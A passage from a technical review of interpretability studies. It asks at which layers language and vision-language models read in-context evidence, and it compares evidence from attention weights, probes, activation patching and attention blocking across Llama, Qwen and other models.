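| linking passage removed | 1.98 | 1.27 | 1.07 |
| answer passage removed | 5.82 | 5.46 | 4.50 |
| direct contribution of linking passage weakened | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| direct contribution of answer passage weakened | 4.68 | 3.48 | 3.42 |

The models need both passages to establish the answer, but almost all of the direct effect on the final choice comes from the answer passage. The linking passage had a direct effect distinguishable from zero only in Llama.

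In the parcel example, other tokens would use the link first. The model might add "red box" to the vector at "parcel" in the question, or add the link to the vector at "cellar" while processing the passage. The answer position would then read mainly from "cellar". So in these models, a single position probably does not read the box and then the cellar. The steps could still happen in order at different positions, but Chen and colleagues do not break these effects down by layer.

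The comparison somewhat favours the answer passage. The substitute differs from the supported answer only in the name, and that name appears in the answer passage. A model could rank the right name higher without following the link, which may be why removing the link had so little effect.

Another of their experiments does vary the depth. On questions with a single piece of evidence, they weakened the information about that evidence already present in the residual stream at the input to a given layer. Doing this a quarter of the way up had no measurable effect in any model. Halfway up, it lowered the preference for the supported answer by 2.61 nats in Llama and 1.10 in Mistral, but only 0.23 in Qwen, which is not distinguishable from zero. Three quarters of the way up, it lowered the preference by between 4.25 and 5.00 nats in all three models.

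Three models of similar size therefore differ widely at half depth on the same task. Llama also finished reading earlier than Qwen2.5-7B in Shi's comparison, at 0.56 of the depth compared with 0.86. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement makes it more likely that the models really differ. However, Qwen's small loss at half depth may mean either that it had not yet collected the evidence or that its upper layers read the evidence again and repaired the damage.

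### Relevant, distracting and random documents

The number of layers a model needs to decide whether a text is relevant also varies. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and adds them to the prompt. It compares relevant documents, which support the answer, with distracting ones, which resemble the question but don't support the answer, and random ones, which were retrieved for a different question.

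They recorded the vector at the last prompt token and used principal component analysis to reduce it to the two directions with the most variation. The clearest layer-by-layer results come from Llama4-17B on trivia questions. At layer 12, prompts with relevant, distracting and random documents overlapped. By layer 23, the prompts with random documents formed a separate group. Those with relevant and distracting documents stayed mixed until about layer 35 and still partly overlapped at the last layer.

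For the parcel question, a page about football would be the random document, and a sentence about somebody else's parcel would be the distracting one. The model can filter out the football page by its general topic, but it can filter out the sentence only after identifying whose parcel it is about. The delay fits the third view well.

However, the early separation may reflect whether the model will refuse to answer. With a random document, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma3-27B declined to answer 97.6% of the trivia questions that it could answer without any document, while the base version declined only 3.8%. The large shift that random documents cause in the final layer also mostly disappeared in base models. In addition, a two-dimensional projection can hide a difference that the model uses, so relevant and distracting documents may separate earlier than the plots suggest.

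From around layer 35, the vectors for prompts with a relevant document moved towards those for prompts with no document, and by layer 46 the two were close. Yeh and Li conclude that the late layers rely more and more on the model's stored knowledge and less on the retrieved text. They may be right, but when a model gives the same answer with and without the document, its final vectors have to become similar anyway because they produce the same word.

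### Training with documents in the prompt

Training can alter how much a model reads without changing its architecture. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026), Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned to answer exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. One group trained with eight documents from the question's field in every prompt, and another with the question alone.

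Uzunoglu and colleagues then gave both groups supporting documents. For each layer, they summed each head's attention from the generated answer to the document tokens and used the highest total. The group that had trained with documents attended to them more in all four fields. The increase was concentrated in the middle layers, so training strengthened reading there more than it extended reading into the top layers.

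Changes in the answers support this result. Models trained on a larger share of documents from the right field did better with supporting documents at test time, but they did worse without documents and followed misleading ones more often. Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained either the attention parts or the perceptrons alone in three of the smaller models. Training only attention made the models better at using supporting documents but easier to mislead, while training only the perceptrons made them better at answering without documents.

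These tests show that training changes how much the answers depend on the documents. Uzunoglu and colleagues measured attention weights in each layer but did not block attention in the middle layers, so their results don't establish that the dependence arises there.

### Layers that cannot look far back

So far, the comparison has assumed that every layer could read the evidence if the model had learned to do so. In many recent models, the design prevents this. Sliding-window layers, such as 18 of Laya's 28, reach only nearby tokens. A linear-attention layer keeps no separate record of earlier tokens. In its simplest form, it adds each token to a matrix S of fixed size and reads from that matrix:

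S(i) = S(i−1) + v(i) k(i)ᵀ

output at i = S(i) q(i)

All earlier tokens share this matrix, so one fact can blur another. Designers therefore mix linear layers with a few full-attention layers in what are called hybrid models.

Qwen3.5-9B, for example, has 32 layers, in a repeating pattern of three linear-attention layers followed by one full-attention layer. Counting from zero, the full-attention layers are 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23, 27 and 31. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave the model a dictionary of eight word pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the word paired with "mango". They removed all layers above a chosen point and read the answer from the remaining layers. Accuracy stayed at chance until they kept layer 19, when it rose about two thirds of the way from chance to the full model's score.

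The design limits where the reading can happen, but it doesn't fully determine it, since four full-attention layers below layer 19 were available and did not produce the answer. The same holds across the Qwen3.5 family:

| Model | Layers | Full-attention layers that do the reading | First and last as fractional depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B and 2B | 24 | 15, 19, 23 | 0.67 and 1.00 |
| 4B and 9B | 32 | 19, 23, 27 | 0.63 and 0.88 |
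| 27B | 64 | 39, 43, 51, 59 | 0.63 and 0.94 |
| 35B-A3B | 40 | 27, 31, 35 | 0.70 and 0.90 |

The 9B model reads at layers 19, 23 and 27 because of its architecture, which has full attention in only some layers. Measurements of this model alone might suggest three separate rounds of reading. Qwen3-8B has full attention in every layer, so the gap near layer 24 when it copies names needs a different explanation.

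Zeng and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that a model determines what to retrieve before retrieving it. They copied the output of the three linear layers just below layer 19 at the last token into a prompt with a question about a different word. Although the dictionary and question in that prompt were unchanged, the model answered the question from the original prompt in 99% of cases. Copying the output of any other group of linear layers had no effect. When they removed the three layers' contribution to the query at layer 19, that layer selected the right entry only about half the time. Removing their contribution to the keys did not affect the selection. Because the test involves only one lookup, it supports the premise of the third view but does not show that a second lookup would come later.

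Other hybrids depend on full attention just as heavily. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off the attention layers in RecurrentGemma and Jamba-Mini-1.6, and the models' retrieval of facts from the text fell to 0%. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that linear layers handle very short contexts well, but that recalling something from more than a few hundred tokens back requires attention. The parcel prompt would be short enough for linear layers by that measure, but Zeng and colleagues' dictionaries were also short, and their models still used full attention for the lookup.

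In multiple-choice models, the layout of layers also limits where the passage and the options can exchange information. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) adapts a Qwen model with 48 linear and 16 full-attention layers to choose among given answers. It removes the causal mask from only the full-attention layers, so passage tokens can take in the question and the options there, while information still flows only forward in the other 48. In an early training run, accuracy on held-out questions was 87.0% with the mask and 88.4% without it.

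### What would refute the view

The third view is compatible with almost any layer number, so it needs a prediction that could fail. It has to predict changes within a single model, because models could differ from one another even if each had its own fixed layer where reading ends, whatever the question.

A fair test would compare the two-step parcel question with a one-step version of the same length, in which the passage states directly that the parcel is in the cellar. The model should have full attention in every layer and answer both versions reliably. The researcher would block attention between the two sentences, so that the passage tokens cannot combine the facts in advance, and then block all later tokens from attending to "cellar" from a chosen layer upward. If the third view is right, this second block will still reduce accuracy when it starts at a higher layer in the two-step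 version than in the one-step version. If the highest starting layer at which the block reduces accuracy is the same in both versions, and stays the same when a third step is added, the view is wrong about that model. The view is also wrong if the model can still answer the two-step question when later tokens read "cellar" only in layers below the one where the red box becomes identifiable.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) comes closest to refuting the claim that reading depth varies with task. It gives each question a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by how much each layer matters. In Llama and Qwen3 models, questions with more steps did not get higher scores, and in arithmetic the later steps used no more depth than the earlier ones. However, the multi-step questions drew on facts in the weights rather than in the context, and the score averages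 over all the tokens of an answer, which could hide a shift at the token where the model makes its choice.

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used single-token answers and put all the facts in the prompt. Their stories describe a chain of two to ten family relations, and the model has to predict how the first and last person are related. They changed one relation, for example from "brother" to "father", and used activation patching to find the layers in which this information left the relation's token and those in which it reached the last token.

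In pretrained models, longer chains generally widened the range of layers that moved information, mostly by making it start at an earlier layer. In longer stories, information left the changed word earlier and, on average, began to reach the last token earlier, though the earlier arrival did not appear in a second set of stories with more varied relations. A longer chain evidently doesn't have to push reading into later layers. It may instead leave more work to do after reading, which would raise c more than b. These stories also contain only relevant sentences, so the model never has to work out which one to read next, a step the third view depends on.

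Training on the task changed the pattern. After Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 such stories, longer chains made the transfer start earlier and finish later. The effect was strongest when they trained all the weights, which also destroyed the models' general command of language. For facts given in the prompt, this is the clearest causal evidence in these studies that extra steps can make reading end in a later layer, but it comes from small models that specialised in the task.

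## Whether attention weights and probes show that evidence is used

Many claims that deep layers "look at" the evidence rest on attention weights recorded while the model ran normally. Others rest on probes, which are also observational. Studies disagree about the depth at which attention peaks, partly because they measure different things.

### High attention behind wrong answers

Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SELFELICIT*, recorded attention at the answer position just before each model produced the first token of its answer. They tested six models from the Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on four reading-comprehension datasets. One of these was HotpotQA, which often requires facts from two passages and labels the sentences that contain them. In each layer, they averaged the weights over all heads and calculated

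relative attention = mean weight per evidence token / mean weight per context token

A value of 6 means that an evidence token receives six times the average attention for the context. In all three model families, evidence sentences stood out far more in the deeper layers, even when the model answered wrongly.

SelfElicit, the method built on this result, scores each sentence by its average attention in the upper half of the network. It puts text markers around every sentence with at least half the top score, tells the model that these sentences are important, and runs it again. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the exact-match score rose from 58.9 to 68.5, while marking the whole context as important raised it only to 60.7. Liu and colleagues report gains of 5.0 to 11.7% across models and datasets, although Mistral-7B's exact-match score fell slightly on questions about news articles.

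The gain shows that late attention picks out sentences that help the model, but not that the late layers used those sentences in the first run. In the second run, every layer has access to the markers, so the better answer could come from better reading of the context at any layer.

Liu and colleagues also compared how well different layers of Llama-3.1-8B rank the sentences. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a random evidence sentence scores above a random non-evidence sentence. It was 59% for the first quarter of the layers, 75% for the second, 92% for the third and 91% for the last. The exact-match score after highlighting changed much less. It was 61.9 with the sentences selected by the first quarter and 63.6 with those selected by the third. One possible reason is that flat attention in the early layers puts nearly every sentence above the threshold, which amounts to highlighting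 the whole context.

### The same Llama model with a peak in the middle

Luo, Cao and Luo (2025), in *AttnComp*, also examined Llama-3.1-8B and found the best evidence heads in the middle layers. They gave the model long articles with labelled evidence, followed by a question, and added up the attention that a stretch of text d receives from the question tokens:

s(d) = average over question tokens i of Σ w(i, j), summed over all tokens j in d

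They calculated this for each head separately. Some middle-layer heads gave the evidence noticeably more weight than heads in lower or upper layers did. Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B showed the same pattern.

AttnComp uses 16 heads from layer 14 to shorten the input of a question-answering system. It ranks 100 retrieved documents by s(d) and adds them from the highest score down until their scores, plus the score of the instruction at the start of the prompt, total 95%. It also drops any document that scores below 1%. Luo and colleagues repeated this with heads from other layers, first unmodified and then after training them to favour relevant documents.

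| Layer that ranks the documents | Accuracy, untrained | Compression, untrained | Accuracy, trained | Compression, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.4% | 38-fold | 41.8% | 8-fold |
| 14 | 44.2% | 6-fold | 44.2% | 17-fold |
| 16 | 40.9% | 19-fold | 43.7% | 15-fold |
| 24 | 26.2% | 215-fold | 43.5% | 8-fold |
| 32 | 26.1% | 216-fold | 41.8% | 6-fold |

The low accuracy of layers 24 and 32 without training may come from the selection rule rather than from a failure to find the evidence. When nearly all the attention weight falls on the instruction, the rule discards nearly all the documents. A 215-fold compression leaves less than one document per question on average, and the accuracy is close to the 24.3% that the model reaches with no documents. These layers may still rank the documents well with the little weight that remains, which would fit the AUROC of 91% in SelfElicit. Training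 only the ranking heads, about 0.5% of the parameters, restored most of the accuracy, so the vectors at these depths evidently still distinguish relevant documents.

### Text and objects in images

A third set of results comes from models that read text as an image. In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned passages into page images and gave them to four vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. They recorded attention from the last token of the question to the patches of the page. In roughly the first half of the layers, patches with evidence received no more attention than other patches. Their share rose sharply from the middle layers on and stayed high up to the last layer.

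Ranking quality was scored by giving each evidence patch at rank r a credit of 1/log₂(r + 1), then dividing the total by the highest total possible. The second half of the network scored higher than the first for every model on all four datasets. The difference was large for Qwen3-VL-8B on news articles (0.47 against 0.26) and tiny for GLM-4.1V on questions from Natural Questions (0.468 against 0.455). Because the comparison only divides the network into halves, it can't show whether scores peak just after the middle or at the end.

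As in SelfElicit, attention to the evidence was high even for wrong answers. Zeng and colleagues then made the true evidence 1.5 times larger and left the rest of the page unchanged. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,000 HotpotQA questions from 31.5% to 47.9%, with 21.9% of answers changing from wrong to right and 5.5% from right to wrong. They conclude that the models find the evidence but often fail to use it. However, the pages used small type, so the model may have attended to the right patches without being able to read the words. In that case, little usable evidence had reached the language layers.

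*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same mismatch for questions about ordinary images. In its examples, attention in layers 16 to 26 concentrates on the right region. In a larger comparison, the deeper layers gave more attention to the evidence even when the model answered incorrectly.

Other visual studies find that the signal weakens again in later layers. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Middle-Layer Attention in MLLMs for Visual Token Pruning*, used 500 pairs of questions, each pair about two different objects in one image. The object relevant to one question served as a distractor for the other, which controls for the possibility that a large or bright object may attract attention whatever the question is. In early layers, the 128 image tokens with the most attention covered both objects about equally. They distinguished the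 relevant object from the distractor most clearly in the middle layers, and less clearly in later ones.

The best layer varied widely between questions, so a smooth average curve with a peak in the middle may describe few of them. Sun and colleagues used each layer's attention to choose which 11.1% of the image tokens LLaVA-NeXT-7B should receive. Attention from the middle layers generally worked best, but the best layer differed between benchmarks.

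*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) measures how well the attention from a caption word matches the pixels that show its concept. The test uses 1,000 captioned images with the pixels marked for each concept, such as "belt" or "mirror". Averaged over models with 1 to 38 billion parameters, the match was best in the middle-to-late layers and fell sharply near the final layers.

### How the measure moves the peak

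| Study | Attention comes from | Measure | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (SelfElicit) | answer position | average head, relative weight | second half, hardly any decline |
| Zeng and colleagues | answer position | average head, relative weight and ranking | second half, high to the end |
| Luo and colleagues | question tokens | individual heads, total weight | middle (layer 14 of 32) |
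| Sun and colleagues | question tokens | average head, ranking | middle, varies by question |
| Chen and colleagues | words in a caption | ranking of pixels | middle to late, then a sharp fall |

Much of the disagreement may come from measuring attention at different positions. In the upper layers, attention to the evidence stays high from the answer position but fades from words inside the prompt. This is possibly because the upper layers at a prompt word mainly prepare a prediction of the next word, which the prompt already contains, while at the answer position the model still has to produce an answer. Position can't be the whole explanation, though, since AttentionRetriever measured attention from question tokens, which are also in the prompt, and found its best layers mostly in the second half of the model.

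Averaging over heads can also change which layer appears to attend most to the evidence. Suppose a model has 32 heads per layer. In layer 14, one head puts 60% of its attention weight on "The parcel is in the red box" and the other 31 put 1% each. The average is (0.60 + 31 × 0.01)/32, or about 2.8%. If every head in layer 25 puts 5% on the sentence, layer 25 has the higher average, although the head that attends most to the sentence is in layer 14.

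An evidence sentence can also have a high relative weight while receiving little of a layer's total attention. If a context of 1,000 tokens receives 5% of a layer's attention, and the rest goes to the start of the prompt and the question, the average context token gets 0.005%. An evidence sentence of 20 tokens at six times this average gets 20 × 6 × 0.005% = 0.6% of the layer's attention. A ranking measure would give this layer a perfect score, even though a measure of total weight would give it almost nothing.

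### Why weight differs from use

Even if all studies agreed on the peak, it would not show where the model uses the evidence. What a head adds at position i because of token j is the weight times a transformed value vector, w(i, j) W v(j), where W is the head's output matrix. Let M be the lead of the right option over a wrong one, and g the gradient of M with respect to the residual stream at that point. For small contributions, the effect on the answer is

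ΔM ≈ w(i, j) · ( g · W v(j) )

A token's effect on the lead is its attention weight multiplied by g · W v(j), so a token with a large weight can have a small effect. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a product g · W v(j) of 0.1 changes the lead by 0.05, while one with a weight of 0.05 and a product of 4 changes it by 0.2. The product can be small because the value vector is short or because it points in a direction that has little effect on later layers. Some attention viewers multiply the weight by the length of the value vector, which corrects only for the length.

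A contribution that increases option B's lead may still be redundant, if information from "red" had already reached the answer position and B would have won anyway. Such attention would look like revisiting in a plot.

Experiments confirm that attention weight is an unreliable guide to whether a model uses evidence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of such experiments, summarises 2019 work by Serrano and Smith in which removing tokens with high attention often had minimal impact, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes caused severe failures. Khan and colleagues found that attention in the model Laya correlated with causal effect at 0.73 across windows of layers but only 0.01 across heads. Attention summed over a layer may therefore help researchers decide where to intervene, at least in that model, but it can't replace the intervention.

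Some researchers now select attention heads by their effect. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) varied how often two symbols occur in a prompt and measured how this changed the model's preference between two answers. To choose heads, they switched heads off and copied heads' average outputs between prompts with different counts. In Pythia-410M, switching off sets of 1 to 12 heads removed 65.5 to 91.6% of the counts' effect. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) also goes beyond measuring attention. It studies a single trained vector that stands in for a whole text and draws 20 to 60% of the attention in some intermediate layers. The paper treats this share as correlational and uses attention knockout in Llama-3.1-8B to test whether the attention matters.

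Interventions also have a weakness, because a model can have two routes for the same information. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) uses pairs of texts that differ in one word to trace safety verdicts in vision-language models. Blocking the final token's attention to that word, even in all layers, left at least 92% of the difference between the verdicts intact, because later tokens already carried information about the word.

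### When a probe can locate the evidence

Probes raise the same problem. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) described models that "know but don't tell". They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and a Gemma model on two tasks. In one, the prompt listed 100 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given one. In the other, it had to answer a question from 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer.

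Researchers trained a linear probe for each layer to predict the position of the right pair or document in the list from the vector at the last token. The best layer's probe was more accurate than the model's own answers, wherever the evidence stood. When the list contained pairs of identifiers, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 13 on, and could locate the right pair even when the model answered wrongly or said the information was missing. Evidence in the middle of the list took more layers to locate.

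The gap between probe and answer is real, but the probe has the easier task. It is trained on labelled examples and only has to choose a number from 1 to 100, while the model has to reproduce a long random string without a mistake. The reported figure for the probe also comes from whichever layer did best. Lu and colleagues note that a model may encode the location and still fail to turn it into a coherent answer.

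The location of the evidence is also different from its content. In the parcel prompt, a probe might show that the answer position encodes "first sentence" before "red" has reached it. A model that encodes the location in layer 13 could be about to read the evidence, so the result is compatible with late reading. The location could also be a by-product of reading that has already happened.

In further tests with 35 to 50 documents, answers were less accurate for evidence positions where the probe peaked in a later layer. Lu and colleagues conclude that locating the evidence in an earlier layer makes a correct answer more likely. But some positions in a long prompt may be harder, which would both delay the peak and lower the accuracy. A causal test would have to make the location available in an earlier layer and check whether the answers improve.

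The models in that study are old, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence about current ones. The study is still useful for its distinction between having information and using it, which later experiments tested by intervening. Wong and colleagues, for example, found a readable copy of the winning option, but the answer hardly depended on it. Khan and colleagues erased one direction in Laya that a probe had found for the option name. The choices stayed the same, but the edit was weaker than a random one, so the test was inconclusive.

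By contrast, the dictionary experiment with Qwen3.5-9B showed that later layers acted on the information about which entry to look up. A location probe does not provide this kind of evidence.

### Which claims survive a causal test

If only interventions count as proof that a model uses evidence, attention curves cannot settle whether late layers read it again. SelfElicit and the study of rendered text do not establish that late layers revisit the evidence, nor do the middle-layer peaks that Luo and Sun and their colleagues found establish that reading ends there. Highlighting a sentence and removing image tokens before the first layer are interventions, but they change the input to every layer, so they cannot isolate the effect of the late ones.

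Patching established that late layers read the calculator's number in Llama-3.1-8B, but the claim of late reading does not hold up for addition in Llama-3-8B. There is much less support for the claim that late layers read the evidence a second time. The best support is still from name copying in Qwen3-8B-Base, which is one simple task in one model.

A direct test could use SelfElicit's setting. A researcher would block attention to the labelled evidence sentences in only the last quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers. The block would have to cover the answer position and every other token after the evidence, since the evidence may reach the answer through any of them. A control run would instead block attention to other sentences that receive equally high attention. If the right answer's lead falls more when the evidence is blocked, the model uses its late attention to the evidence. Comparing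 questions the model gets right with those it gets wrong would then show whether, for wrong answers, this attention has no effect or too weak an effect.

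## Whether evidence reaches the answer directly or through other tokens

A model can stop attending to the evidence tokens and still read copies of the evidence at relay tokens, such as the word "box" in option B of the parcel prompt. A researcher who blocks only the answer position's attention to the passage would then see little change, and might wrongly conclude that the upper layers no longer use the evidence.

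*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) separates direct paths, in which one token attends to another, from indirect paths, which pass through at least one token in between. Indirect paths are far more numerous. In a model with six layers, the answer position can read the evidence directly in any layer, which gives six direct paths. A path through one other token needs one layer to copy the evidence to that token and a higher layer for the answer position to read it. That gives 6 · 5 / 2 = 15 combinations for each token in between, or 300 for twenty tokens. Most of these paths probably carry very little information, but nobody can tell from the architecture which ones matter.

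### A relay in a six-layer model

Suppose "red" is the evidence token and "box" in option B is the relay token. The relay token copies the evidence in layer 2. The answer position reads the relay token in layer 4 and the evidence token in layer 5. Reading the relay token adds 3 to option B's score and reading the evidence token adds 1, so B scores 4. Option A, the next-highest option, scores 2 whatever the researcher blocks.

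| Link the researcher cuts | Score of B | Score of A | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 2 | 2 | B |
| evidence to answer position (layer 5) | 3 | 2 | 1 | B |
| relay to answer position (layer 4) | 1 | 2 | −1 | A |
| both | 0 | 2 | −2 | A |

Cutting the direct link halves the margin, but the model still answers B. On a thousand questions like this one, accuracy would stay at 100%, whereas cutting the relay link would reduce it to zero.

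Context masking can mislead in the same way. If a mask hides the passage from all later tokens from layer 3 upward, the relay token already has its copy and B still wins by 3 to 2. Accuracy alone would suggest that reading ended in layer 2, but the margin correctly shows that it continued until layer 5. Two researchers could therefore run the same experiment on the same model and take opposite sides in the dispute about reading depth because they used different measures.

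Accuracy also depends on the competing option's score. If option A scored 3.5, either cut would change the answer, and if it scored 0.5, neither would. The paths are the same in all three cases, and so is the loss of score from each cut, which is 1 for the direct link and 3 for the relay link. Studies should therefore report margins as well as accuracy. Khan and colleagues do so for the swapped names in Laya. Without a block, the option with the correct name led the option with the correct description by a median of 12.2 logits. When the markers could not read the names in layers 14 to 17, it trailed by 22.4, so the block changed far more than a few close decisions.

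A report should also name the positions that lose access to the evidence, not just the layers. In the calculator test by Kawada and Kellis, whether early or late layers mattered more depended on the choice of positions. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) controls the question tokens and the answer tokens separately, and notes that vectors stored from an earlier turn of a conversation still contain information about the image after the block begins.

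Finally, a model may read evidence through a route even when cutting that route does no harm. In the example, the contributions of the two routes add up, but in a real model either route may be enough. If later layers need to receive "red" only once, B's score could stay near 4 after either cut and collapse only after both. A researcher who tried the cuts only separately could wrongly conclude that neither route matters. Laya's markers show how well one route can make up for the loss of another, since they keep their accuracy without direct access to the passage.

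### A question that survives a cut link

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) investigates why vision-language models often do worse when the question comes before the image. The NaturalBench test counts a group of four image-question pairs as correct only if all four answers are right. With the same content, Qwen3-VL-8B got 27.0% of groups correct when the question came first and 35.1% when it came last.

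For 250 yes-or-no pairs, they blocked the answer position's attention to the question, to the image or to a random stretch of text of the same size. The block covered all 36 layers. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| What the answer position cannot read | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| random text | +0.4 | −0.8 |

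With the question last, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 53.2% when the answer position could not read the question. Abhinandan and colleagues explain that the model can still answer because every other position can read it. The question's content reaches the punctuation after it and the closing instruction to answer yes or no, and the answer position then reads those tokens. Abhinandan and colleagues infer this route from how transformers generally work and don't trace it token by token. The 5.6-point drop is what the direct link adds to this indirect route.

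The zero for the image in the last column matters more here, because the image contains the evidence. With the question last, the question tokens come after the image and can read it in every layer. The answer position apparently gets the image information from those tokens, unless the model answered these questions without using the image. With the question first, hardly any text follows the image, and the same cut removes the model's whole advantage over guessing. How much an answer depends on direct reading may therefore vary with the prompt, particularly with whether suitable tokens come between the evidence and the answer. The parcel prompt has plenty of them, since the question and all three options follow the passage.

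A question placed before the image could still reach the answer through the image tokens. These tokens come after the question, and measurements by Abhinandan and colleagues show that the question changes the tokens' vectors. Cutting the link to the image would then remove information from both the image and the question. Abhinandan and colleagues may therefore go too far when they take the zero for the question in the other column as a sign that the model hardly consults a question in this position.

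The experiment reports only accuracy, so the margin could have shrunk in both cases where accuracy did not change. Accuracy also had little room to fall. The model gets 75 to 79% of single pairs right on the full benchmark, but is less than nine points above chance on these 250.

Repeating the question after the image raised the share of fully correct groups from 27.0% to 35.0%, about as high as when the question came only after the image. A short cue in the same place reached only 29.2%. The improvement seems to depend on having the question's content after the image, either because its tokens can then select the right evidence from the image or because the answer position can read the question nearby.

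### Distracting images and the text after them

An earlier study, *What's in the Image?* (2024), found that text tokens hold a compressed description of an image. The model could still name the main objects and some spatial relations when the generated words could not attend to the image, but it no longer gave meaningful responses when the prompt text could not attend to it.

*Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether irrelevant images interfere by the same route. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions about one image and added five irrelevant images. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right option in every rotation of the option list. Under this rule, among the questions the model answered correctly from the relevant image alone, it got 2,323 wrong when the irrelevant images were added and still got 4,118 right.

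With five distractors, the model's average accuracy across the rotations fell by 13.1 points. Naming the relevant image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 points, so failure to find that image explains little of the drop.

They then blocked attention to the distractors in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28 layers, counting from zero. In the direct condition, only the answer position lost access. In the text condition, all text after the last image lost access, including the question, options, instructions and answer position. A third condition cut off every position outside the distractors, including the tokens of the relevant image.

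| Positions that cannot read the distractors | Spoiled answers repaired | Correct answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| answer position only | 3% | 2% |
| all text after the images | 47% | 5% |
| everything outside the distractors | 56% | 5% |

Blocking the answer position from reading the distractors in all 28 layers also repaired just 3% of answers, so this direct reading hardly matters. Nearly all of the repair comes from blocking the other text tokens from reading them. In the name-copying study by He and colleagues, surrounding tokens mainly guided later attention and did not store the name. The distractors don't seem to work that way. If they led the question tokens to steer the answer position towards the wrong image, blocking the direct reading should have repaired many more answers.

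The full block also repaired 92% of the answers that the text block repaired. A large overlap is expected, because the full block cuts every link that the text block cuts and others too, so the figure doesn't show that 92% of the interference passes through text. The full block repaired 56% of the spoiled answers, and the text block repaired about three quarters of those same answers (43% of all spoiled answers). In the remaining quarter, the interference may have travelled through the relevant image, whose tokens can read any distractor that comes before it. Another 4% of the spoiled answers recovered only under the text block, which suggests that the full block's extra cuts sometimes do harm.

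The text seems to pick up the distractors mainly in the middle layers. Blocking its attention to them repaired 19% of the spoiled answers in layers 0 to 8, 47% in layers 9 to 17 and 7% in layers 18 to 27. So the late layers contribute little by reading the distractors directly, though they may still read the copies in the text. Huynh and colleagues did not test whether the answer position reads those copies, which would require blocking its attention to the question and options. The attention weights are at least compatible with this step, since the answer position's attention to the question and options peaks at 46% in layer 14, while its attention to the images never exceeds 13%.

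The study follows content that misleads the model, and correct evidence may reach the answer differently. Huynh and colleagues note an earlier finding that models take fine visual detail directly from the image. The text block also doesn't separate the question from the options, so it can't show which of the two relays the content.

### When a block damages more than a link

A cut that is too narrow can make reading look unimportant. If the cut is too wide, reading can look more important than it is, because the layers above the cut receive vectors that never occur when the model runs normally. The answer may get worse because of those vectors rather than because evidence is missing.

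Huynh and colleagues tried a fourth block that illustrates this. In the same layers, it stopped every image from reading anything before it, including the other images and the opening text of the prompt. It repaired 10% of the spoiled answers and damaged 57% of the correct ones, rising to 86% on questions about object size. The blocked links cannot have carried anything the damaged answers required, because each question concerns a single image and the model had answered all of these questions correctly from that image alone. The damage therefore does not show that the images depend heavily on one another.

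One likely cause is that the block cuts the images off from the first token of the prompt, where attention heads often place surplus weight. Mamidanna and colleagues kept this token available in their arithmetic experiments. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) likewise leaves attention to the first and the current token in place, to keep the model in a reasonable state. Training with the restriction may also reduce the damage. When Huynh and colleagues fine-tuned the model with a similar restriction on the images in layers 14 to 27, its average accuracy with distractors was 67.0%, about the same as the 66.6% of a model fine-tuned without it. This restriction covered different layers from the block, but the result suggests that the damage came partly from applying a restriction the model had not been trained with.

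The wider version of the block in *Ask Twice, Look Twice* has a similar problem. With the question first, Abhinandan and colleagues blocked attention to the image from every position after the question, rather than from the answer position alone. Accuracy fell by 20.4 points to 37.2%. A model that had only lost the image should guess and get about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right, so a result this far below half suggests that the block itself skewed the answers. Because the image also comes after the question, the wider block may have stopped image tokens from attending to each other.

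*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) separates two effects of removing a component. Removal deletes the component's information, but the replacement value may also feed later layers false or inconsistent information, which the paper calls spoofing. To reduce spoofing, the method replaces the component's output with the constant that harms performance least. In tests on circuits, the measured loss was much lower with this constant than with values from a contrasting input, even though a constant deletes at least as much information. Part of the loss in ordinary ablation experiments therefore comes from the replacement value.

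Activation patching can have the same problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in two dimensions. Suppose all natural vectors lie within a distance r of the origin, and two of them are (r, 0) and (0, r). A patch that combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) produces (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin, outside the natural range. Such a vector is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate pathways that the model never uses on real text. Copying a whole vector, as in the calculator experiment, avoids this fault, but the copied vector is still surrounded by vectors from a different prompt.

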